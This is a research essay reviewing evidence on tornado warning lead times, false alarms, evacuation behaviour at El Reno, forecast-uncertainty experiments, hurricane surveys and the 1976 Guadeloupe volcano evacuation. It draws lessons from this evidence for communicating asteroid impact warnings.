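Raw comparisons of tornadoes with and without warnings can be misleading. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death* (Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain, 2024) counted 12,889 tornadoes with a warning between October 2007 and the end of 2023, of which 298, or 2.3%, killed someone. Among the 9,698 without a warning, 0.8% did. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that a warning nearly triples the chance that a tornado kills someone.

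Forecasters spot dangerous tornadoes more easily, which biases comparisons between tornadoes with and without warnings. The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale rates tornadoes from 0 to 5 by the damage they do. About 16% of all tornadoes rate EF2 or higher, compared with 93% of the deadly tornadoes that had a warning. The same bias affects comparisons between short and long warnings. Simmons told Live Science (*Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*) that the largest storms stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they almost inevitably have longer lead times.

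Controlling for strength removes only part of the bias, because two tornadoes with the same rating can differ greatly in size and wind speed. On 31 May 2013 the widest tornado on record, 4.2 km across, passed near El Reno, Oklahoma. Mobile radar measured winds above 135 metres a second, far above the 90 at which the top category, EF5, starts. But the NWS rated the tornado EF3 because it crossed mostly open country and hit few buildings (Hatzis and Klockow-McClain, *A Spatiotemporal Perspective on the 31 May 2013 Tornado Evacuation*, 2022). If the more violent of two EF5 tornadoes is also easier to forecast, its extra deaths will appear in the model as an effect of the longer warning.

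The official lead time, which usually runs from the warning to the moment the tornado forms, can also differ from the notice people had. Forecasters had issued a warning for the El Reno storm by 5:36 pm, the first report of a tornado came at 5:55, and the tornado lasted until 6:45. By that measure the lead time was about 19 minutes, but someone at the far end of the track could have had more than an hour's notice.

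The finding about long lead times also depends on just five tornadoes. If, in a hypothetical case, 35 deadly tornadoes with long warnings killed two people each and five killed 20 each, the average would be 4.25 deaths, compared with two without those five. In a 2006 conference version, *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter had already called the results for deaths "highly sensitive to several killer tornadoes".

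Simmons said that the study was not an argument against longer lead times. The data did not record how people died, so he and Sutter could not tell whether the extra minutes had failed to help or had led people to do something dangerous, such as driving. They later dropped the claim that long warnings are associated with more deaths. In their book *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes* (2011), they conclude that casualties fall as lead time rises to 15 minutes, but that longer lead times do not reduce them further.

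It is easier to explain why the benefit of longer warnings would level off than why it would reverse. Hoekstra, Butterworth and colleagues asked 136 visitors to the National Weather Center in Norman, Oklahoma, how much time they would need to take shelter (*A Social Perspective of Warn on Forecast*, 2009). The average answer was just under 9 minutes, or about 14 if they gathered their belongings first. Another ten minutes of warning does not help people who are already in the safest room.

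The plateau would come later for people who receive the warning late. Black and Ashley cite an estimate that automated telephone calls and special alert radios can reach about 90% of people within ten minutes, compared with 40% for sirens and 10% for broadcasters. Someone who depends on television may not receive the warning until 15 to 30 minutes after it is issued.

Some people also die despite hearing a warning. Of the 1,136 people killed by tornadoes between 1986 and 2007, more than three-quarters died while their county was under a warning. After an outbreak killed 57 people in February 2008, investigators found that most people had known of the danger and received warnings, according to UCAR's *Tornado warnings and public response*.

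### Whether the pattern holds in newer records

In October 2007 the NWS stopped warning whole counties and began warning only the area threatened by each storm. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that this would reduce the area under warning by 70% to 75%. Chatwin and colleagues compared tornadoes before and after the change. They recorded whether each tornado killed anyone, rather than how many people it killed, so that one catastrophe could not dominate the result.

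| Period | Chance that a tornado killed someone, as the lead time grew |
|---|---|
| 1986–1996 | fell up to 15 minutes, then no clear pattern |
| 1997–2007 | rose slightly at first, then fell up to about 25 minutes |
| 2007–2011 | no clear pattern |
| 2012–2023 | flat up to 15 minutes, then rose, but within the margin of error |

They found no statistically significant relationship between lead time and deaths, and concluded that the way to reduce deaths lies elsewhere. The data do not support a conclusion that strong. Their 95% margin of error for each group of tornadoes is

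$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share that killed someone and $n$ is the number of tornadoes. With 300 tornadoes and a share of 2.2%, the range runs from about 0.5% to 3.9%. A long warning could halve the risk and the difference would not show up. They also did not adjust the comparison for strength, so the bias that makes long warnings look bad is still present. If the link is flat despite that bias, longer warnings may be helping a little.

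The best-supported claim is the oldest one, that some warning is better than none. The newer data do not confirm that deaths rise with more than 15 minutes of warning, and they do not clearly confirm that the first 15 minutes help.

After a severe outbreak in 2011, critics wanted fewer false alarms, and Chatwin and colleagues suggest that forecasters responded by waiting until they were more certain before issuing warnings. The share of tornadoes that struck with no warning rose from 34% in 2007–2011 to 47% in 2012–2023, and very short warnings became more common. Whether fewer false alarms would justify less warning depends on how much harm false alarms do.

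### False alarms

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter used data from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes do more harm in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they changed how they defined the areas and the period they used to calculate the ratio. False alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size, so they concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other.

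This is better evidence than the lead-time result because it does not depend on five storms. But it is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter observed casualties, not what people did after a warning. A third factor could also raise both the false-alarm ratio and the death toll. Black and Ashley found that the mid-South has many more warnings than reported tornadoes, and they suggest that darkness, forest and hills hide some tornadoes. A warning counts as a false alarm if nobody confirms a tornado. Tornadoes at night also kill more people, because many are asleep and miss the warning. The model can adjust for the hour, but probably not for everything that distinguishes places like the mid-South. Other factors that Fricker and Friesenhahn (2022) list include the shares of mobile homes and older residents.

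For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 households by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events and asked what people had done. For each increase of ten percentage points in a county's actual false-alarm ratio, the odds that people sheltered rather than did nothing were about 39% lower. The researchers called this the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link and urged caution. Only 11% of the numbers they sampled led to an interview, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65.

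Oddly, the households had little idea of the false alarm ratio. Almost 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the true ratio was above 50% in most places, and people in counties with more false alarms did not reliably report more of them. Their estimates of how often false alarms occurred did not predict whether they acted. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate the ratio, or the ratio may reflect some other feature of the county. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

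People also disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% defined it as an event that did not happen as predicted, and 35% as an unjustified warning. A few per cent thought it meant a test or a siren fault.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of 12 south-eastern US states and found no link between a county's actual false alarm ratio and how people there responded to warnings. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the true figure for their counties averaged almost 90%. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning, possibly because people who take shelter every time notice how often no tornado follows.

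| | Actual false-alarm ratio | Ratio that people perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter, casualties | higher ratio, more deaths and injuries | did not measure |
| Trainor and colleagues, behaviour after 17 events | higher ratio, less sheltering | no link with action |
| Lim and colleagues, recalled behaviour | no link with action | higher ratio, slightly more action |

The two surveys conflict less than the table suggests. In the south-eastern sample, about 30% of people lived in counties where every warning over five years had been a false alarm, so they all had the same false-alarm ratio and it could not explain differences in their behaviour. The typical county also had only about 12 warnings in that time, so a single confirmed tornado would move its ratio by eight percentage points. Both problems would hide a real effect. However, the results of the casualty study and the telephone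 survey may both reflect differences between places that have nothing to do with trust. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers set the ratio themselves, but the participants are not in danger.

A high rate of false alarms probably does some harm, but the evidence does not suggest that compliance collapses. When Lim and colleagues asked people how they would react after a false alarm, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38% that they would second-guess it. When nothing happened, the feelings that changed most were relief and gratitude, and people were no angrier than during the warning.

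A false tornado warning takes little of people's time, though. Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county warnings between 1996 and 2004, which the study of the warnings' cost values at \$2.7 billion, or less than \$12 an hour. A needless evacuation, such as the one on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe in 1976, can keep a household from home for months. People's relief that no disaster came may fade faster after such a long disruption, and tornado surveys cannot show how fast.

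### What people say they would do with an hour

Tornado warnings typically come about 15 minutes ahead, but a research programme called Warn-on-Forecast aims to extend this to an hour or more. Forecasters now wait to issue a warning until radar or a spotter shows signs of a tornado. The programme would instead use computer models to predict which storms will produce one. National Geographic's *Night tornadoes are twice as deadly* reports that the National Weather Service credited the technology with giving two hours' notice of an EF3 tornado that hit Carter County, Missouri, and with saving lives.

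Visitors to the National Weather Center gave an average ideal lead time of 33.5 minutes, and 46% thought a warning could come too early. Hoekstra and colleagues also asked them to describe in their own words what they would do with 15 minutes of warning and with an hour.

| Action mentioned | 15 minutes | One hour |
|---|---|---|
| Take shelter | 73.5% | 52.9% |
| Look for more information | 11% | 43.4% |
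| Leave the area | 6.6% | 24.3% |
| Gather or secure belongings | 3.6% | 11.7% |

This is milling on a small scale, and it fits Lindell and Perry's account of people who believe they have time to spare. Almost half of the visitors (48%) said the situation would feel less life-threatening with an hour's notice, while 9% said it would feel more so. Some of those who did not mention shelter may have assumed they would take it later. The sample was small, and people who tour a weather centre probably know more about tornadoes than most.

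Surveys elsewhere found that similar shares of residents would flee even without a long warning. Hatzis and Klockow-McClain cite one from Austin, Texas, in which 18% of people said they would flee their home to get out of a tornado's path, and one from Calgary, Canada, in which about 17% said they would either drive away or go to a sturdier building nearby.

Traffic counts suggest that fewer people flee by car in practice. Hatzis and Klockow-McClain examined hourly counts from Oklahoma City for 2011 to 2018 and found that traffic usually fell after a tornado warning, probably because drivers went indoors. They then searched six metropolitan areas for days when a warning coincided with a sudden reversal in the main direction of traffic at a fifth or more of the counting stations, as would happen if many people fled and then came home. They found three such days, all in Oklahoma City, and the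 reversal was far larger on one of them than on the other two.

### El Reno

On 20 May 2013 an EF5 tornado killed 24 people in Moore, a suburb of Oklahoma City. Eleven days later the El Reno tornado was moving towards Oklahoma City during the Friday rush hour. Television broadcasters told viewers they would not survive above ground and should drive south if they had no underground shelter. The main flow of traffic reversed at 14 of the 33 counting stations in the area, and for three hours most of the combined traffic on the north–south roads was southbound.

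On Interstate 35, the count at one station fell from 7,133 vehicles an hour at 6 pm to 888 at 8 pm, most likely because the cars had stopped moving. On a normal Friday in May, it falls from 8,509 to 5,593 over the same hours. Garfield (2014) estimates in *Disaster Averted* that thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of motorists fled, and that some abandoned their cars to look for shelter. Nobody knows the true number, because traffic counts don't distinguish people who were fleeing from people who were driving home.

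The tornado dissipated before it reached the city. It killed eight people, all of them in vehicles, including three experienced storm chasers. Hatzis and Klockow-McClain cite a projection by Garfield and a colleague that a tornado of the same size and force could have killed 225 drivers if it had hit the stationary traffic. The projection assumes that half of the drivers in the most violent strip, 200 metres wide, would have died.

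Hatzis and Klockow-McClain argue that most of those who fled would have been safer at home. An EF5 tornado kills 1% to 2% of the people in the permanent houses it destroys, while a violent tornado lifts 18% to 31% of the cars it hits off the ground. These figures aren't directly comparable, because not everyone in a lifted car dies. No one had measured how much sheltering in place reduces casualties before *An Agent Based Modeling Approach to Protective Action Decision Related Travel* (2024) tried to simulate it. Even so, the gap is wide enough to support advising people in solid houses to shelter there.

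GBH's *No universal best practice to save yourself from tornadoes* (2013) quotes Moore's city manager, Steve Eddy, who said that thousands of people left the town on 20 May and that the toll would otherwise have been higher. The traffic counts show no mass reversal that day, although they might not register a few thousand people. Leaving early can work for an individual with an open road. UCAR's *A terrible tornado* describes how the NWS office in Norman accepted that some people would leave whatever it advised, and told them hours ahead to go well before a storm approached and to expect traffic jams.

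El Reno is weak evidence that long warnings cause flight, because the people who fled had just seen what happened in Moore, and people they trusted on television were telling them to go. It does show that people can each act sensibly and still put themselves in more danger as a group. Garfield and Smith (2014), in *Sheltering Behavior during 2 Major Tornadoes in 2013*, conclude that deaths may not fall steadily as lead time increases, because the public's response does not change in proportion to lead time.

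Flash floods that evening killed 13 people, more than the day's tornadoes did, according to NOAA's official review of the forecasts and warnings, *May 2013 Oklahoma tornadoes and flash flooding*. The NWS had issued flood warnings, but none of the residents interviewed for the review knew of them. One woman had to leave an underground shelter with seven other people when it began to fill with water. After an impact, a fire overhead could similarly trap people sheltering in basements.

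### What a minute would be worth before an impact

The tornado evidence suggests a simple way to value extra notice:

$$\text{lives saved by one more minute} = m\,(r_0 - r_s)$$

where $m$ is the number of people who complete a protective action in that minute, $r_0$ is their risk of death without it, and $r_s$ is their risk with it. The value is zero if nobody can finish anything useful in the time, or if the action does not make them safer.

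Robertson and colleagues estimate that in the outer zone of an impact, an overpressure of 2 psi would kill about 7% of people caught by surprise, compared with about one in a million in a good shelter. At that pressure, each minute in which 100 people reach a basement saves about seven lives. At 1 psi, seven such minutes save one life. Once everyone with a basement is in it, more time saves no one else that way, but it would still help people without one reach a neighbour's basement or a public shelter.

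People close to the impact point have to evacuate, and 15 minutes of warning is nearly useless to them. More notice keeps helping until the roads have cleared, which may take days. The plateau at 15 minutes applies to tornadoes, where people can shelter in interior rooms, so it is no reason to hold back an asteroid warning.

Less than a day's notice would be the most awkward amount, because several hours are enough for people to pack and set off but not for a city to empty. Astronomers have never had more notice than that of an asteroid that went on to strike. Where the blast pressure reaches 4 psi, about 32% of people caught by surprise would die, compared with 0.3% of those in a good shelter. If a car gives no more protection than being caught by surprise, someone who leaves such a shelter and gets stuck on the road in that area would be about 100 times as likely to die as someone who stays.

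With so little time, officials would do better to reserve the roads for people near the impact point and tell those farther out who have good basements to shelter in them. They would have an advantage over the forecasters at El Reno, because a tornado can turn towards people who are fleeing, but astronomers could say exactly where an asteroid would fall. Drivers would at least know which way to go.

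## Experiments with hypothetical forecasts

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a forecast, keep everything else the same, and compare the groups' choices. This separates the effect of the forecast from differences between places, which the tornado surveys could not do. Researchers cannot do this in a real disaster such as a hurricane, because everyone in its path gets the same forecast.

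### A game about icy roads

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues devised a computer game to test whether people make better decisions when a forecast includes its uncertainty (*A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*). Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her doctoral student Jared LeClerc adapted the game for a series of experiments, which LeClerc describes in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

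Each player runs a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each of the 120 rounds is a winter day with a forecast of the overnight low. Salting the roads costs \$1,000 of play money. Leaving them unsalted costs nothing if the temperature stays above freezing and \$6,000 if it does not. The player then sees the actual temperature. Players who chose well earned about \$5 to \$10 in real money.

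By the cost-loss rule, players should salt whenever $p$, the chance of a freeze, is at least 1,000/6,000, or 17%. Luck affects the final balance, so LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, which is \$1,000 for salting and $6{,}000 \times p$ for not salting.

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports the first experiment, with 284 students in the analysis. All saw a forecast temperature, and three of the four groups also saw other information. For half the game, the researchers doubled the typical forecast error. The table covers the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts.

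| What players saw | Average loss per decision, compared with the best choice | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | \$330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice to salt or not | \$293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and a percentage chance of freezing | \$223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and "20 out of 100 days like this" | \$205 | 2.82 |

Seeing a probability cut the loss by about a third, or three-quarters of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. It also kept players salting when the forecasts got worse. On comparable days when salting was the right choice, players who saw a probability salted more often after the forecast errors doubled (72%, up from 64%), while the others salted less often (58%, down from 63%).

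The remaining 134 students saw the less accurate forecasts first, and for them the type of forecast made no difference. They then trusted the more accurate forecasts less than students who had seen those first (2.36 compared with 2.86). Asteroid forecasts would come in the same order, because the first ones are the vaguest.

### Advice and false alarms

The advice in the game came from a computer program that applied the 17% threshold correctly, so a player who always followed it would have made the best choice every day. Yet players with advice did not do significantly better than players who saw only a temperature forecast. On average, the players with advice followed it for three days and then stopped. During the more accurate half of the game, the program recommended salting on 42 of 60 days, and on 25 of those the roads did not freeze. In a second experiment, with 164 students, LeClerc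 explained the arithmetic behind the advice to one group and its long-run benefit to another. Neither explanation raised trust or improved the average decision.

The game probably understates what an official order can do, because a computer program has none of a government's authority. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the hurricane surveys, in which official orders are among the factors most strongly linked to leaving. The game is better evidence of how quickly people stop following sound advice when they learn the outcome every time and most of the advice proves unnecessary.

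LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, then varied the false alarms directly by changing the chance of freezing at which the program recommended salt. They also lowered the penalty to \$5,000, which made 20% the correct threshold for salting. The analysis covered 354 students, some of whom saw only the advice while others also saw the chance of freezing. The table combines both groups.

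| Program recommends salt from | False-alarm ratio | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that players agreed with the advice no more often than people who had never seen it. Reducing false alarms from the top row's rate to the bottom row's raised trust by a little under half a standard deviation. Compliance rose and then fell back, perhaps because the program with the fewest false alarms also missed most of the freezes.

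Among players who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. But adding the probability to the 20% advice saved an average of \$59 per decision and raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. This suggests that officials can protect better against the cry-wolf effect by stating the odds than by waiting longer to warn.

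False alarms had a modest effect in the game, but the researchers tested only false-alarm ratios from 53% to 68%. Asteroid evacuations at the cost-loss threshold would have a far higher ratio. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* quotes Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a newer study of the effect, as saying that a lot of research "hints" that frequent false alarms make people more reluctant to respond. The laboratory evidence for this is also only suggestive.

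### A small chance of something rare

Percentages can discourage people from acting even when the risk is high enough to justify it, which matters for asteroids. In the first experiment, when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, players who saw a probability salted less often than players who did not, although salting was the right choice. Players who gave a percentage cut-off for salting put it at about 31% on average, almost twice the correct figure. Only two said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty.

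LeClerc's explanation draws on the finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people tend to gamble when every option is a loss. In their best-known example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 for certain and another had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. When the same programme was described as letting 400 people die, only 22% chose it. Salting and evacuating both mean accepting a certain loss to avoid a larger, uncertain one.

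The theory also holds that people tend to give a small chance of a large loss too much weight when they read about it and decide once, but too little when they learn the odds from experience, because the rare event usually doesn't happen. The salt game mostly tests decisions from experience. A resident facing an asteroid would be reading about a risk that nobody nearby had lived through, so they might overreact where the players underreacted.

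To test a rare event, LeClerc gave 286 students a 60-day version of the game in which the temperature might fall to 0°F or below on one day. Treating the roads for such cold required a special salt that cost \$2,000. Going without it would cost \$12,000 if the extreme cold came, so the threshold for buying it was again 17%. Some students saw the percentage chance of extreme cold, some saw only the expected temperature, and some read how many times greater the odds were than on a typical winter night.

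| Chance of extreme cold | Bought special salt: percentage shown | Bought special salt: temperature only | Bought special salt: odds compared with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (not worth buying) | 15% | 28% | 41% |
| 17% (worth buying) | 17% | 38% | 65% |
| 24% (worth buying) | 18% | 74% | 91% |
| 31% (worth buying) | 29% | 83% | 91% |

Each cell has only about 24 people making one decision each, so the individual figures are rough. But the overall gap is wide, with 19% of students who saw a percentage buying the protection, compared with 55% of those who saw only a temperature.

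A percentage given alone could therefore keep people at home when they would do better to leave, since evacuating for the central European impact became worthwhile at a probability of only 2.3%. Forecasters can hardly leave the percentage out, because an asteroid either hits or misses, and at a 5% chance of impact the single best forecast is a miss. A forecast low of 3°F, by contrast, is a warning even without a probability.

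Comparing the odds of an impact with those on an ordinary day would get people's attention. An asteroid 50 metres across hits Earth about once in 1,000 years, so a 1% chance of one on a stated date is about 3,700 times the usual odds. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance would be about 37 times the usual odds, and few people should leave home for that. The comparison also persuades people who don't need to act, such as the 41% who bought special salt unnecessarily.

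Combining a percentage with advice looks more promising. In a third experiment, with 170 students, players who got both made decisions worth \$87 more on average than players who saw only a temperature. The figures do not support LeClerc's conclusion that the combination also prompts action at low probabilities. Just above the threshold, players with both failed to salt on 51% to 60% of days, compared with 55% for players with only a temperature.

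The findings are relevant to current practice because the US National Weather Service is asking its regional offices to use more probabilities, according to *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* (2023).

### When the forecast changes

Forecasters sometimes hold back an update because they fear that changing a forecast will reduce people's trust in them. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, tested whether it does with 398 students, who advised schools on whether to close for snow. In each of 130 rounds, the students saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday for snow on Wednesday. They lost 2 points if they advised closing, and 6 points if they advised staying open and six inches or more fell. The forecasts came from historical records, and half of the students also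 saw the chance of six inches or more.

Students trusted the forecasts less when the snowfall turned out differently. Including probabilities in the forecasts reduced that loss of trust and led to better decisions. When Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's, trust went up. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that the change alerted students to the uncertainty and made them more careful. Earlier snow experiments, some of them included in Burgeno's *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (2022), had found that changes lowered trust, though by less than errors did. Those experiments used small, artificial changes of about two inches. It is unsettled whether changing a forecast raises or lowers trust, but errors consistently do more damage.

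That is encouraging for asteroid forecasts, because an impact probability that climbs and then drops to zero has changed a great deal but ends up right. The probabilities have to be sound, though. In one of the earlier experiments, the event happened half the time whatever probability the students had seen, and the probabilities did no good. The researchers also measured only trust in the quality of a forecast, which they distinguish from trust in the intentions of whoever gives it. An agency's record of forecasting snow would not reassure people who suspect it of hiding something.

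### Few experiments go beyond a few days

The students in the snow experiment saw forecasts one and two days ahead, and the tornado study by Hoekstra and colleagues compared warnings of 15 minutes and an hour. The nearest example with a longer warning is about climate. In 2012, LeClerc showed 784 readers of a weather blog a projected warming of 3°F and a sea-level rise of six inches, and varied the year when these would occur as 2015, 2025, 2050 or 2100. Half of the readers also saw a range around each figure, and they trusted the projections slightly more than the others did (3.82 compared with 3.62 out of 6 for temperature). The survey measured trust, concern and readers' own estimates, but did not ask anyone to pay for protection.

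This leaves a gap between about two days and three years, where most of the useful warnings in the Rubin simulation fall. Researchers could fill it with a simple experiment, giving people the same chance of impact on the same town, varying the impact date from three days to three months away, and asking on which day they would leave.

### What people say they would do in a hurricane

Scenario surveys describe a storm and ask people whether they would evacuate. *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions* (Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues, 2015) analysed answers from 804 residents of the Miami and Houston–Galveston areas, surveyed in May 2012. Respondents rated how likely they were to evacuate on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The average was 3.09 for a forecast that a hurricane would hit where they lived and 4.13 for an evacuation order. Each person rated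 both situations in the same survey, so some of the gap may reflect a feeling that an order ought to count for more.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each factor was associated with the intention to leave, holding the others constant. A coefficient of 0.4 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on that factor scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on intention to leave.

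| Factor | After a forecast | After an order |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to keep the family safe | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Not wanting to be stuck in the area afterwards | 0.42 | no clear effect |
| Seeing the home as vulnerable to wind | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Having made an evacuation plan | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Pets that make leaving difficult | no clear effect | −0.21 |
| Relying on official and other public information | no clear effect | 0.25 |
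| Relying on family, friends and own experience | 0.11 | no clear effect |

Some of these factors partly restate the answer they are supposed to explain. The question about family asked whether people agreed that they would evacuate *because* they wanted to keep their family safe, so anyone who agreed was also saying that they would go. Having a plan is better evidence, since people either had one or did not, although people inclined to leave are also more likely to plan.

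On average, respondents put the chance of a major hurricane in their area in the next year at 47%, compared with about 4% to 7% based on past hurricanes. Their estimates were not clearly linked to their intentions. That is a reason not to worry too much about teaching the public the exact odds of an impact.

*What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* also used a hypothetical hurricane. The strongest predictors of intention to evacuate were the belief that leaving would reduce harm and the expectation of getting hurt at home. Together, such beliefs explained much more of the variation than worry, fear, or views of the wind, surge and rain. This agrees with the petrochemical-town surveys, in which opinions of sheltering mattered more than fear of the hazard. But people who have already decided to stay may also convince themselves that leaving is pointless, and a single survey cannot show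 which came first.

If people evacuate because they believe leaving will protect them, officials would have a strong argument for evacuating before an asteroid impact. A hurricane evacuee may drive into flooding or a tornado, but someone far enough from a known impact point is safe from the blast.

### What people think about asteroids

Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed 2,971 people in the United States and Britain in February 2023. When asked how likely an asteroid impact was in their lifetime, more than half did not choose the lowest option, "less than 1%", which the researchers treat as accurate.

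Its accuracy depends on the size of asteroid people had in mind. Tonry estimates the chance of an impact over 50 years at about 0.25% for an asteroid of 140 metres or more, but about 5% for one of 50 metres, which could destroy a city. Someone thinking of Tunguska would have been right to choose a higher figure.

Melamed and colleagues also cite a 2018 Pew poll in which about two-thirds of Americans called planetary defence a top priority, second among the goals for the US space programme. In a separate survey, respondents ranked an asteroid impact as the second least likely of 100 possible concerns. People can correctly rank a danger among the least likely and still overestimate its probability, as the hurricane respondents did with a much more familiar threat.

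In the 2023 survey, 35% wanted more money for planetary defence, 53% wanted the same amount and 12% wanted less. Only 28% had heard of DART, five months after it struck its target. Scientists were by far the most common first choice for a trusted source, ahead of heads of state, the UN secretary-general, foreign leaders and space companies. This ranking supports using astronomers to confirm the forecast, but it does not show that people would follow an evacuation order from them.

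Respondents also preferred a deflection mission that launches early to one that waits until the asteroid is close. Waiting lowered approval by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. People seem willing to have a government act before the danger is certain, at least when they don't have to evacuate.

None of these surveys asked people whether they would leave home, and no published survey seems to have done so. In *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, Wier and McAleavy presented a design for doctoral research on how the public, emergency managers and asteroid experts perceive the danger. They describe existing research on the question as limited. Interviews with the managers and experts start in spring 2027, and an online questionnaire for the public will follow. The questionnaire will recruit volunteers and people they refer, so it cannot estimate what share of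 a population holds a view. It is also about how people see the risk, which is different from what they would do about it.

### From an answer to an evacuation

Survey respondents can tick "extremely likely" without paying for a week away from home in lost wages, fuel and hotel bills, and they probably overstate their willingness to bear those costs. LeClerc cites a press figure that 40% of residents ignored mandatory orders as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". Four years later, respondents from Miami and from the part of Texas that Ike hit rated their likelihood of leaving under an order at an average of 4.13 out of 5. The two figures are on different scales, but it would be unwise to read the second as a compliance rate. Players in the salt game did have to pay for protection and bought too little, although losing a few dollars is very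 different from losing a house or a life.

Participants also decide alone, with no neighbours to watch and no spouse to persuade. Lazo and colleagues asked people to imagine that their neighbours had evacuated, and found that an evacuation order raised intentions to leave more than this did. But imagining that neighbours have left has a much weaker effect than seeing that they have.

Differences between groups should be less affected by these problems than the amount of protective action in each group, because nobody in either group was in danger. If students protect themselves less when given a percentage than when given a temperature, the missing danger is unlikely to be the whole reason. Still, Huang's comparison of real and imagined hurricanes shows that even the direction of an effect can differ. The laboratory results are a good guide to which wordings to test in real warnings, but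 they don't reliably predict how many people would evacuate.

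## Volcanoes: evacuations that last for months

People living near volcanoes have often had weeks or months of warning while they had homes and animals to lose, a situation no experiment has reproduced. Volcanic unrest can include earthquakes, escaping gas, swelling ground or small steam explosions, and it may lead to a major eruption or die away. Among familiar hazards, it is the most similar to a forecast impact, because scientists can identify the place long beforehand but cannot tell whether, when or how strongly the volcano will erupt.

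The main difference from an asteroid impact is that a volcanic evacuation has no set end date. Because the date of an impact is known, residents could stay home until the last week before it and return the same day if the asteroid missed.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière is a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Earthquakes beneath it increased for a year before it exploded on 8 July 1976. About 25,000 people fled that day without being ordered to, and nearly all were home within two weeks, according to the timeline in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014).

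Scientists disagreed about the cause. If magma (molten rock) was rising, it could produce a blast like the one that destroyed a city on nearby Martinique in 1902. If heat was only boiling the groundwater, the explosions would probably stay small. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris institute of earth physics, thought the danger was low and left for Ecuador in late July. Robert Brousse, who led a committee of scientists appointed by the government, thought it was serious. On 10 August John Tomblin, a seismologist based in Trinidad, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, which gives 12.5% overall.

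Days later, analysts reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of new magma near the surface. By Bayes' rule, such a finding changes the odds of magma as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{glass, if there is magma})}{P(\text{glass, if there is none})}$$

Tomblin's 25% equals odds of 1 to 3. If fresh glass were ten times as likely with magma as without it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the odds would become 10 to 3, or 77%, and the chance of a large eruption would rise from 12.5% to about 38%.

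On 15 August, Brousse, Tomblin and the head of the local observatory told the prefect, who represented the French state on the island, that the process was irreversible. The prefect had begun moving people three days earlier and now ordered everyone to leave within 24 hours. About 73,000 people left and about 2,000 refused. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

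No major eruption came. The volcano produced 26 steam explosions by March 1977, and they killed nobody. The glass came from an eruption in 1530. Tazieff returned at the end of August, contradicted Brousse and said that people could safely work in the zone by day. In October the institute dismissed him as head of the observatories. An international committee recommended in November that residents return, and the evacuation officially ended on 15 December, although some people stayed away for about six months.

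Although the evacuation proved unnecessary, it was not necessarily a mistake. In 2007 Hincks and six other volcanologists estimated how likely each sign would be with and without rising magma, then combined the signs that observers had recorded in 1976. For 31 August, they calculated a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption. They knew how the crisis had ended and acknowledged that they could not fully recreate the thinking of 1976. But even Tomblin's 12.5% exceeded the thresholds of 10% or less that the cost-loss rule gave for Vesuvius and Auckland.

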